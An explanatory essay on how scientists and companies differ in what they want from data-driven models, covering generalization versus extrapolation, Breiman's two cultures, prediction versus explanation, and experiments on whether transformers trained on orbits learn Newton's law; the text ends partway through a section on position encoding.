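# How scientific and industrial uses of data-driven AI models differ in goals, and why industry has driven recent AI methods

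## Two ways of using a model fitted to data

A data-driven model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from fitting many adjustable numbers to data, rather than from laws its programmers wrote in. Phone keyboards use such models to guess the next word, and biologists use them to predict the shapes of proteins. The mathematics can be much the same in both cases, but the purposes may differ. In *Learning from learning machines*, Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) argued that this difference matters a good deal. In their view, scientists mostly want a model to help them understand the world, while companies mostly want it to solve a particular problem and earn a return, and the companies' purposes have steered the recent development of AI methods.

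The paper has more than thirty authors, most of them at American national laboratories and universities. Six received funding from the company Pattern Computer. The paper calls for a research programme, and its account of the current situation also serves to show why the programme is needed. The account is therefore worth checking, though this is no reason to dismiss it.

### Fitting a model and scoring it

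Fitting starts from examples that pair an input, such as the opening words of a message, with the right answer, such as the word the writer typed next. The program makes a prediction for each example, and a formula called the loss turns the errors into a single number. An algorithm then changes the program's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss, and the process repeats many times. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains models for Gboard, its phone keyboard. One Japanese model went through 3,000 rounds of adjustment, each using data from 6,500 phones.

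Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, single operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Large companies have announced data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many useful models need very little compute by comparison. The Gboard models have at most 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues trained them on as few as 14 machines.

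A low loss on the training examples proves little. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a page from the manual of a software library for machine learning, gives the reason: a model that only repeated its training answers would score perfectly and predict nothing useful about new cases. Developers therefore keep some of the data out of training, usually a random portion, and score the finished model on that. This is a held-out test. If f is the model, L the loss, and (x_1, y_1) to (x_M, y_M) are the held-out pairs of inputs and answers, then

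test error = (1/M) × [L(y_1, f(x_1)) + … + L(y_M, f(x_M))]

Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, treat this average as an estimate of the generalization error, which is the expected loss on a random future example. The estimate is good for future examples from the same source as the held-out ones, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for examples from elsewhere.

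A benchmark lets competitors use the training data however they like and ranks their models by their results on a shared held-out test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay by Moritz Hardt for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes companies competing on the image benchmark ImageNet over details as fine as the difference between two breeds of spaniel. Chief executives now tell shareholders how their models score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Hardt also reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet carries over well to other collections of data, but the accuracy figures do not, even when the collections are similar.

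Scientists, like companies, use benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces their spread from engineering into the empirical sciences, and counts John Jumper's share of a 2024 Nobel Prize as the first for benchmark-driven research. Any difference between scientists and companies must therefore lie in what they do after they have a model's score.

### Two loops

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues draw that difference as two loops. Both start with collecting data and fitting a model. In the product-data loop, a company builds the model into a product, collects more data as people use it, and trains a better model on the larger supply. In the hypothesis-experiment loop, scientists draw a hypothesis from the model, design an experiment to test it, and use the new data to revise the model.

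Gboard, Google's keyboard, is an everyday case of the product-data loop. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) write in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that the keyboard benefits from models derived from many users' typing. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million encrypted uploads in about six days from phones whose owners had not opted out. To judge a new English model, Daly and colleagues ran an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Each group contained 3.5 million devices. They measured, among other things, typing speed and how often people changed the words the keyboard offered. An earlier Google paper, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), adds another measure, the share of suggestions that match the word the user finally chooses.

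In the 2026 test, the key measures of usability stayed level, but privacy improved (the limit on how much the model can reveal about any one phone became three times stricter) and training time fell from two months to three weeks. So "better" in this loop means better at whatever the company has decided to improve, which need not be the model's accuracy. The A/B test is also a proper controlled experiment, but its purpose was to decide which version of the keyboard to ship, and that did not require a theory of why people type as they do.

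*Machine learning-led semi-automated medium optimization reveals salt as key for flaviolin production* (Zournas, Incha and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study, illustrates the other loop. It shares an author, Hector Garcia Martin, with the 2021 paper. The researchers wanted a bacterium to make more flaviolin, a compound from which other useful chemicals derive. They could vary twelve or thirteen ingredients of the liquid in which the bacterium grows. They could not try every combination, because even ten ingredients at five concentrations each give 5^10 recipes, nearly ten million.

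They began with two rounds of widely varied recipes, chosen without a model. A model fitted to those results then proposed the next batch, which included recipes with high predicted output and recipes whose predictions were most uncertain. A partly automated laboratory could test up to fifteen recipes in three days, and the results were added to the training data. In one campaign, the best recipe came from a model fitted to just 23 earlier ones. Flaviolin output rose by 60 and 70 percent in two campaigns, and a third campaign raised the yield per gram of glucose by 350 percent.

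Zournas and colleagues analysed which ingredients most influenced the model's predictions. Common salt came first in two campaigns and second, behind glucose, in the third. The best recipes contained eight to nine times the usual amount of salt, close to the most that the bacterium can tolerate. This was surprising because, by standard reasoning about the bacterium's metabolism, coping with salt should draw carbon away from flaviolin production. The model revealed an effect that a biologist would want to explain, but why salt helps remains unknown from these experiments.

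In the laboratory, the scientists used the model to choose which data to collect next, including data from conditions that nobody had a practical reason to try. Google gets whatever its users type. But the laboratory work had mixed aims. Zournas and colleagues worked largely in public laboratories, yet they describe their method as a route to commercially viable production. Sorting the two loops by employer would therefore misclassify some work.

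The word "industry" needs the same care. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues use it mainly for internet, social media and related companies, while granting that other industries increasingly use AI too. Today the word also has to cover AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the paper defines "industry" partly as those industries that "have driven much of the recent developments in AI methods". Taken literally, that makes it true by definition that industry drove recent methods. Testing the claim requires first deciding which companies count, based on what they sell, and then looking at what they developed.

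### Generalization and extrapolation

A model generalizes when it performs well on new data of the same kind as its training data, and extrapolates when it performs well on data from different conditions. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues hold that AI developers nearly always judge their models by how well they generalize, whereas scientists expect a good model to extrapolate far beyond its training data.

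Whether a test measures generalization or extrapolation depends on how the developer splits the data. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019) used 1,030 measurements of concrete strength in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*. In one test they held out a random quarter of the data, which measures generalization. In another they trained only on mixes with a cement-to-water ratio below 2 and tested on mixes with a ratio of 2 or more, which measures extrapolation.

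Pion-Tonachini and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that predicts the area of a rectangle from its sides. They give no numbers, so suppose the training data are rectangles with sides from 1 to 10, and therefore areas of at most 100. Suppose also that the model is a random forest, a common method that averages the outputs of many decision trees.

Each tree starts from a random sample of the training rectangles. The algorithm splits the sample in two at some threshold, such as whether the first side is longer than 8.5, then splits each part again, and so on until it has many small groups. For a new rectangle, the tree predicts the average area of the training rectangles in the group it falls into. One group might contain the rectangles 9 by 9, 9 by 10, 10 by 9 and 10 by 10. Their areas are 81, 90, 90 and 100, so the tree predicts 90.25 for any rectangle in that group.

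Now try a rectangle of 20 by 20. As *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains, the candidate thresholds are midpoints between training values, so every threshold here lies below 10. A side of 20 therefore falls on the same side of every threshold as a side of 10, and the forest's output for 20 by 20 is exactly its output for 10 by 10. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu give the general result. A forest's prediction is a weighted average of the training outputs, with weights that are never negative and sum to one, and so

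smallest training output ≤ prediction ≤ largest training output

The prediction cannot exceed 100. The true area is 400, which the rule "multiply the sides" gives at once.

Besides having a ceiling on its output, the forest can be wrong about rectangles whose areas are well within the training range. A 20 by 2 rectangle has an area of 40, but the forest outputs about 20, the same as for a 10 by 2 rectangle. A held-out test on a random selection of the small rectangles would reveal neither error.

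This problem also occurs with real data. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu tried to forecast corn yields in Iowa, where better seed and farming methods have raised yields over the years. A random forest cannot forecast a record yield. Its typical error for 2015 was slightly over 10 percent larger than that of ordinary linear regression, a far simpler method.

One should be careful about what the rectangle shows, though. It is tempting to conclude that data-driven models cannot extrapolate and that laws can. But suppose we fit the formula A = s_1^a × s_2^b to the same small rectangles, leaving the data to determine a and b. Taking logarithms turns it into a linear equation,

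log A = a log s_1 + b log s_2

and ordinary regression gives a = 1 and b = 1. This model also came from data, and its output for 20 by 20 is 400. What separates it from the forest is inductive bias, the kinds of pattern that a learning method favours when the data leave several possible. Somebody had to guess that a product of powers was the right form, of course, and in real research that guess may be most of the work.

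Scientists do not always want extrapolation either. *Model calibration using ESEm v1.0.0* (2021) presents software for building emulators, fitted models that imitate a slow scientific simulation with less computation. It lists the random forest's inability to extrapolate as one of the method's advantages for climate problems. The forest's outputs are averages of what the simulation produced, so a forest trained on one simplified climate model automatically conserved water and energy.

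### Three claims to test

In their 2021 paper, Pion-Tonachini and colleagues make three claims. The first is that scientists fit models mainly to understand the world and choose new experiments, while companies fit them to make products that perform well, earn money and produce more data. They support this with arguments about explanation and the treatment of outliers. The second is that the loops shape the methods, so techniques developed for products tend to predict what will happen but give little insight into how or why. The third is that industry's goals drove much of the recent innovation in AI methods. They don't support this historical claim with a count of methods or a detailed history of any one method, and they don't specify how much of the innovation they mean.

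Each of these claims could be true while another is false. One method might serve scientists and companies equally well even if they want quite different things. The loops might shape methods even if universities had invented most of them. The historical claim is the easiest to get wrong because it is about goals. Companies may have produced most recent methods simply because they could pay for the compute and staff. In that case, a count of company papers would show who did the work but not that commercial goals directed it.

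## Arguments that prediction and understanding are different aims

Statisticians were already debating prediction and understanding in 2001, when environmental regulators and credit-card lenders were among those paying for predictions. The statisticians' debate included most of the arguments that Pion-Tonachini and colleagues made twenty years later, and some of the best objections to them.

### Two cultures of statistics

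In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman pictured nature as a black box, where inputs such as a patient's blood tests go in one side and an outcome such as death or survival comes out the other. An analyst may want to predict future outcomes or to learn how nature connects the inputs to the outcomes.

Breiman divided analysts into two cultures. Those in the data modelling culture assume a formula for how the inputs produce the outcome, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights from the data, check that the formula fits reasonably well, and draw their conclusions from the weights. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process that produces the outcome as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on held-out data. Breiman put 98 percent of statisticians in the data modelling culture and thought this had harmed the field.

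Breiman's views came from thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which chemical compounds contained chlorine. A trained chemist could often tell from a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which it breaks, but the agency sampled thousands of compounds a year and had too few chemists. Breiman fitted a decision tree to 25,000 known compounds. In a held-out test, it was right 95 percent of the time for both compounds with chlorine and those without. The agency needed an answer for each compound and did not need a new theory of how molecules break.

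Breiman thought that both cultures pursued prediction and understanding, and that the algorithmic culture was often better at both. He argued that if an assumed formula is a poor imitation of nature, its weights describe the formula rather than nature. The essay is easy to misread as setting the two goals against each other. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020) recalled first taking it as an attempt to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them.

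Breiman supported this with records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient would survive gives an error rate of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression, a standard formula-based method for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4 percent, and a random forest had one of 12.3 percent. The two models also differed in which of the 19 measurements appeared to matter most. The regression's weights pointed to numbers 7 and 11. To find out what the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled one measurement at a time among held-out patients and counted the extra errors, which pointed to numbers 12 and 17. When he reran the regression using only 7 and 11, its error rate was 22.9 percent, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Using only number 12, its error rate was 15.7 percent, better than with all 19 measurements.

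So the more accurate model did give better information, at least about which measurements predict death. That does not establish whether those measurements have anything to do with its cause. Measurements 12 and 17 were so closely related that either could replace the other, and another of Breiman's own arguments implies that this difficulty is general. With 30 possible inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five. Many of the resulting formulas will predict almost equally well, but each gives a different account of which inputs matter. In a comment printed with the essay, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac went further, suggesting that if one accurate model depends heavily on some input, somebody can find an equally accurate model that does not use it at all.

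The statistician David Cox, in another of the comments, argued that much prediction concerns conditions quite unlike those that produced the data (now called extrapolation), as when a government asks how many cancers it would prevent by cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He accepted that a purely empirical method may do better when the new cases closely resemble the old ones (now called generalization), as in real-time flood forecasting.

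A third commentator, Emanuel Parzen, renamed Breiman's two goals "management" and "science". He wrote that the goal of management is profit and practical answers for the short run, while the goal of science is truth. This is very close to the 2021 contrast between industry and science. But Parzen also noted that the t-test, which scientists use to judge whether two averages really differ, began as a management tool for making better Guinness. A method developed for commercial reasons can serve science well, so different aims need not lead to different methods.

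### When a false model predicts better

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, from predictive modelling, which applies models to data to predict new observations.

A theory might hold that trust in an online shop causes people to buy from it. Researchers can't measure trust directly, so they use answers to a questionnaire and fit a function f that links the answers to purchases. A researcher who wants to explain the purchases needs f to match the theory's causal relationship as closely as possible, while one who wants to predict them needs f only to give accurate predictions.

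One might expect the true relationship to give the best predictions anyway. It need not, because the expected error of a fitted model has three parts. For squared errors,

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is variation that no model could remove. The bias is how far off the model would be on average if one fit it to many samples of data. The variance is how much its predictions would change from one sample to the next.

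A false model can predict better than the true one. In an invented example, the noise is 10 and the true formula has ten causes, several of them weak. When a researcher fits the true formula to a small sample, its bias is zero, but it has so many weights to estimate that its variance is 6, for a total error of 16. A shorter formula that leaves out the weak causes is false and has a bias of 1, but its variance is only 2, for a total error of 13. The shorter formula is better for prediction, but it can't be used to find out whether the weak causes exist, because it assumes that they don't.

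If there is ten times as much data and variance falls in proportion, the totals become 10.6 for the true formula and 11.2 for the false one, so the true formula now predicts better. Shmueli similarly quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa as saying that the two aims might lead to the same model if data were unlimited or noiseless. A company with records of millions of users therefore has less reason than a small laboratory to prefer a false formula on these grounds.

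Other differences remain however much data there is. The barrel in which a wine matures affects its quality, so it belongs in an explanation, but it is no use to someone forecasting the quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Information can also predict an outcome without causing it. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict users' film ratings at least 10 percent better than its own system. One of the leading teams found that knowing which films a user had chosen to rate helped to predict the scores. Details of actors and directors did not make its best models more accurate, but Shmueli points out that a study of why people like certain films would need those details. Such a study would also have to reject the blend of many models that won the prize, since nobody could connect its parts to a causal hypothesis.

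Shmueli drew her distinction between explanation and prediction within science. She thought that many researchers neglected prediction and wrongly assumed that a model that explained well would also predict well. Of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals, only 52 made predictive claims based on data, and only seven of those built or tested their predictions properly. In that field, at least, scientists were doing too little prediction, the aim that the 2021 paper associates with industry.

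### Outliers and explanations

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues applied a distinction between kinds of analysis to kinds of organization. Seven of them, including the first author, listed their funder, the company Pattern Computer, as an affiliation, so the paper is hardly a complaint by academics about business.

One of their arguments concerns outliers, data points that lie far from the pattern in the rest of the data. To a company, they argue, an outlier is usually an error to clean up or a risk to hedge, because it may make a product perform badly or bring bad publicity. To a scientist, it may be the first sign of a discovery. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, the theory was sound but the calculation left out a planet, Neptune, which astronomers then found. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but explaining this required a change in the theory itself,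 and the orbit helped to confirm general relativity. Scientists can't determine from the size of a misfit whether the theory is wrong or something is missing from the calculation.

Calling a data point "far" from the others requires a measure of distance. Statisticians have standard measures of how unusual a point is in a linear regression and how strongly it affects the fitted line. A neural network learns its own internal representation of the data, in which the meaning of distance is much less clear. A network can therefore predict well on average without giving scientists a reliable way to identify surprising points.

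Companies and scientists do not differ consistently in how they treat outliers. Payment fraud teams look for rare and strange transactions, and scientists discard many outliers that come from faulty instruments. But an outlier may have wider consequences in science. A fraud team needs to decide whether to block a payment, whereas an astronomer who finds an unusual result and rules out a faulty telescope may have to revise a theory.

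The other argument depends on two words that many writers use interchangeably. By explainability, Pion-Tonachini and colleagues mean how well people can describe the inner workings of a particular model. By interpretability they mean how well people can use the model to learn about the world that produced the data. (Breiman used "interpretable" for a model simple enough to follow, which is closer to their "explainable".)

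A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a model's output, can explain a model without explaining what the model predicts. Suppose a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the map highlights a hospital's label in the corner of the image, perhaps because that hospital treats more severe cases. The map would be useful to the model's developer, but it would reveal nothing about lungs. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues hold that learning about the world takes counterfactual reasoning, which means asking what would happen under conditions that the data do not contain and then testing the answer. In the flaviolin study, the ranking that put salt first was a fact about the model, and only testing recipes in the laboratory could show how the bacterium responds to salt.

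### What counts as real and what counts as true

The physicist David Hogg and the mathematician Soledad Villar reached a similar view in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024) by asking what each field takes to exist and what it accepts as true. In machine learning, they argue, only the data exist. They infer this from how developers behave. Developers don't mind if two training runs end with quite different parameters, as long as the predictions agree. They can also replace a network of 23 layers with one of 42 without asking what the extra layers stand for. The field's standard of truth is whether a model does well in a held-out test.

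Physicists believe in forces, energies and wave functions, almost none of which they can observe directly, because successful theories need them. They also expect a theory to do more than fit the data. It should explain several kinds of data and agree with well-established principles such as the conservation of energy. General relativity explained only a little new data at first. Hogg and Villar argue that physicists accepted it quickly because it also resolved conceptual problems in the older theory of gravity. Similarly, the discovery that the universe is expanding let astronomers predict the redshifts of newly observed galaxies, but it mattered because of what it showed about the universe's age and history.

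This describes how scientists now judge theories but doesn't prove that they are right to judge them that way. Hogg and Villar concede the point. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, and they expect it to be replaced in turn, while the observations remain. They even suggest that the sciences might benefit from moving slightly towards the machine-learning view.

On the view that prediction and understanding are different aims, data-driven models are still safe to use in the parts of a scientific project that have to work but that nobody needs to understand. One such part is calibration, where astronomers need to remove the quirks of a telescope's detectors but not explain them. Another is removing backgrounds. The Milky Way shines in front of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and cosmologists can subtract the Milky Way's contribution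 without a physical theory of it. A very flexible background model can even make the final result more cautious, because it could fit a signal as if it were background. If a signal still remains after the subtraction, the case that it is real is stronger.

The same goes for decisions that have to be fast. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider must keep or discard the record of a particle collision within a tiny fraction of a second. Hogg and Villar add the condition that the laboratory must preserve the exact model it used, so that later analysts can work out what kinds of event it tended to discard.

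### Two ways to be precisely wrong

Trouble starts when scientists treat a model's outputs as if they were measurements. Suppose a model estimates the ages of stars from their light. For one group of old stars, every estimate is 0.2 billion years too low and also has a random error of about 0.4 billion years. For any single star the random error is the larger problem. Now an astronomer averages the estimates for 10,000 stars in the group. If the random errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the random error of the average is

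0.4 / √10,000 = 0.004

The 0.2 error does not cancel, because every estimate shares it. It now amounts to 50 standard errors (0.2 / 0.004), so the astronomer's result looks extremely precise but is wrong.

A held-out test can easily miss bias in a model's predictions. When a star's light carries little information about its age, the guess with the smallest expected error lies close to the average age in the training data. The model therefore underestimates the ages of old stars and overestimates those of young ones, and these errors balance across the whole held-out set. Hogg and Villar demonstrated this by training a small neural network on 4,096 simulated stars. In a held-out test, its estimates were noisy but not strongly biased. They then used the network to estimate the ages of 100,000 more simulated stars and averaged the results by distance from the centre of the galaxy. At the two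 ends of the range, the averages were wrong by about 30 standard errors.

The network was not extrapolating, since all the simulated stars came from the same process. Its estimates had some bias in return for less variance, a trade that can improve individual predictions under Shmueli's formula. Averaging the estimates then removed the variance and left the bias. In this case, Hogg and Villar advise using the 4,096 measured ages and ignoring the 100,000 estimates. They say the bias can be corrected in principle, but researchers seldom have enough validation data to measure it accurately.

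A company that chooses an advertisement for each user separately might never notice such a bias, but it could make the astronomer's mistake if it averaged predicted spending over a large group of users.

They also warn about emulators, fitted models that replace slow simulations. Cosmologists compare their observations with enormous numbers of simulated universes, and the simulations for a single modern experiment could use up all the scientific computing capacity of the United States. Emulators make such projects feasible.

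Hogg and Villar imagine two cosmology experiments that both rely on emulators. Experiment A gives the expected values, while experiment B gives a startling result about neutrino masses that conflicts with other measurements. A small fault in an emulator could have caused either result. Checking either with the full simulations would be extremely expensive, and funders would have far more reason to pay for checking B. Scientists would therefore probably catch an error that produces a surprise but miss one that produces the expected answer. Over time, this confirmation bias shifts published results towards what scientists already believed, even if everyone involved is honest and careful.

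Astronomers found Neptune by paying special attention to surprising results, but this practice also means that unsurprising results get less scrutiny than they deserve.

Scientists rarely repeat full simulations, but Hogg and Villar give two reasons why failing to check results is a bigger problem with emulators. Emulators greatly reduce the computation needed for the first analysis but not for the check, so checking seems less worthwhile than before. Checking is also more necessary because an emulator doesn't exactly reproduce the simulation. They see no simple solution except re-running everything, which would eliminate the emulator's computational savings. Choosing at random, in advance, which results to check would at least keep expectations from influencing the choice, but most of the errors would remain undetected.

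### Working here, next month

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) makes the most recent of these arguments, and does so without reference to profit. It sets out thirteen theses about models that help governments, hospitals and other institutions make decisions. The fifth thesis separates operational from scientific generalization. A model generalizes operationally if it keeps working on the cases one organization will see in the coming months. Scientific generalization requires a finding to hold at other times and places, so it is closer to extrapolation.

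De Unánue and Sobrino give the example of a prosecutor's office that uses a model to rank cases. Staff give the high-ranked cases more attention, interview more of their witnesses and analyse more of their evidence. The ranking therefore affects which cases succeed, and the next version of the model is trained on those outcomes. This is a product-data loop, even though the office sells nothing. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that such a model has to do better than whatever the office did before, but need not work anywhere else or reveal any lasting truth about crime.

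They conclude that institutions should train on earlier cases and test on later ones, because a random split would mix past and future and hide changes in conditions. They make an exception for protein structure prediction, astronomy and materials science, where the world does not react to the model's output and a random split may be good enough.

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that the random held-out test suits industry but falls short in science. The 2026 paper takes nearly the reverse position, that the test falls short in institutions and may suit science. They disagree less than it seems, because a random split can mislead in both settings. Next month's prosecutions may not come from the same source as last year's, and neither may the results of an experiment under new conditions. Hogg and Villar's simulated stars did come from the same source, and the model still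 gave a wrong answer about the galaxy. Whether the test is adequate depends on each project's question, rather than on whether the project is scientific or industrial.

### Objections to the contrast

Companies often need to know what causes what, and internet companies run A/B tests to find out. Hoadley reported that Fair, Isaac's clients insisted on credit scores they could understand, and that lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a score before anyone could use it. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues themselves mention a hiring tool that Amazon had to abandon because nobody understood its decisions well enough to fix it.

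A defender of the contrast can answer that these companies wanted only limited knowledge. Google could A/B test its keyboard without a theory of typing. A readable credit score is explainable in the 2021 sense because it shows how the lender's model treats a missed payment, but it needn't show why people miss payments. Hoadley's account of changing conditions supports this answer. The link between people's records and their later repayments shifts over time, so Fair, Isaac redeveloped some of its core products every 18 to 24 months. The company could refit its model without knowing why the link had shifted, which an economist would want to know.

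That answer works for lenders and websites, but much less well for a drug company choosing a dose for patients unlike those in its trials. Such a company has strong commercial reasons to understand the drug's mechanism. The first claim of the 2021 paper is therefore best read as a claim about internet and social media companies, which Pion-Tonachini and colleagues mainly had in mind.

The opposite objection is that scientists often want predictions. Shmueli lists several scientific uses for them, including comparing rival theories and searching for new hypotheses. Prediction can also show how much a theory leaves out. If a black-box model predicts far better than the best available theory, the measurements contain a pattern that the theory doesn't account for. If it predicts only slightly better, more theorizing about the same measurements may add little.

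In all these uses, prediction serves understanding, so they fit the contrast in aims. Flood forecasting fits it less easily because its purpose is to warn people in time. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not fit it either. Hogg and Villar treat AlphaFold as a success in a setting where performance mattered more than understanding.

They deal with such cases partly by defining natural science, for the purposes of their argument, as the study of the natural world with the primary aim of understanding it. They exclude engineering questions, such as which protein sequences might help to treat diabetes or where in Canada there might be new uranium deposits, and they admit that this is "a bit unfair". By that standard, the search for a better flaviolin recipe was engineering too. They also don't count practical mastery as understanding, so a program that predicts protein folding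 accurately does not thereby understand it. These exclusions make it nearly true by definition that natural scientists want understanding.

The definition doesn't weaken the paper's main argument, because the two biases are a risk for anyone who uses models in the ways the paper describes, whatever the work is called. But because of the definition, the paper can't serve as evidence of what scientists in general want.

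Both papers also cited AI's track record. In 2021, Pion-Tonachini and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet transformed science as it had transformed society, and they attributed much of the gap to the difference in goals. In 2024, Hogg and Villar could find no long list of breakthroughs that machine learning had made possible. AI has advanced very quickly since then, but the argument that prediction and understanding are different aims doesn't depend on that record, because people can want different things from a model however well it works.

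## Experiments on whether accurate models have learned the underlying law

If a model that predicts well had also learned the law behind its data, the difference between scientific and industrial aims would hardly matter, because a scientist could extract the law from a model that a company had trained for accuracy. Researchers can test whether a model has learned the law by training it on data from a process they already understand and looking for the law inside it, or by testing it on events stronger than any in its training data.

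### A transformer that predicts orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions very accurately without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict planetary positions and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law.

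They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. The simulations gave 20 billion tokens, the units in which a transformer processes data.

The model's predictions for held-out solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

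Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G × m_1 × m_2 / r²

where m_1 and m_2 are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer, which means training it further on a small new dataset, to output this force instead of the next position. They began with our own solar system and supplied 1 percent of the true forces. The model's predictions for the rest were poor.

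They then fine-tuned it on a larger set of about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a method from the sciences that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m_1))

which leaves out the distance and one of the masses altogether.

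To check that the task was possible, Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on a much simpler model that was given the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities in each system. This model predicted a force by averaging the forces in the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the regression method worked and there were enough examples for a model that started from the right quantities. But the transformer had to work out those quantities from positions alone, and the comparison does not show that any network could have done so.

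The force on a light planet depends on both its own mass and its sun's, but its orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the force is difficult to infer from the orbit. To address this, Vafa and colleagues put two true forces from every test system into the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body noticeably moves the other. That model also implied a wrong law, in which the force fell exponentially with distance.

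### Measuring inductive bias

Force might simply be an unusually hard thing to learn. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. The way a model fills in the gaps between a handful of examples reveals its inductive bias. If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should fill the gaps according to masses, positions and velocities. For orbits the probe works like this:

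1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the true state, such as a random weighted sum of the planet's position, velocity and mass.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained transformer on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. Use the copy to predict the quantity for many other points on many other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 invented quantities, each with a fresh copy.
5. Take pairs of orbit points and check how similar the copies' predictions are for the two points. Compare this with how similar the predictions are from a model that has the true state.

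The probe checks whether the transformer treats two situations alike when they are physically alike. It doesn't score accuracy, because 100 examples leave more than one reasonable way to predict the remaining cases. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, each given only as a list of moves. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 percent of the time, which might suggest that it was tracking the board.

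Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so the board is the state here. The researchers labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled sequences and calculated two rates:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

Both measures are necessary, since a network that always output 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while a transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the games therefore did not make the network more likely to generalize from the board, and it lowered the second score.

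This is probably because the training task did not require knowing the whole board. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and a network trained only to predict moves can treat them as the same board. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another network to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

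The networks still learned something about the board that carried over to a new question. When fine-tuned to tell which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one 75 percent. Networks with better probe results also tended to do better on such questions, which is some evidence that the probe measures a useful property.

These were small networks, each trained on one kind of data, and it is unclear what they imply about large general models. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the orbit but did not identify the values as forces. Most of the results were poor. But the test covered only five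 solar systems, the researchers could not fine-tune the models, and the models are now well behind the best. The test has little bearing on what the largest current models can do, especially since such models were trained on text about Newton's law and could apply it if they recognized the problem.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to how it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network had to learn from the data which positions were close together.

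Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned the coordinates poorly. They used a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to a known quantity. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. Calculating a distance from such inaccurate coordinates would be difficult, and the force depends on the distance squared.

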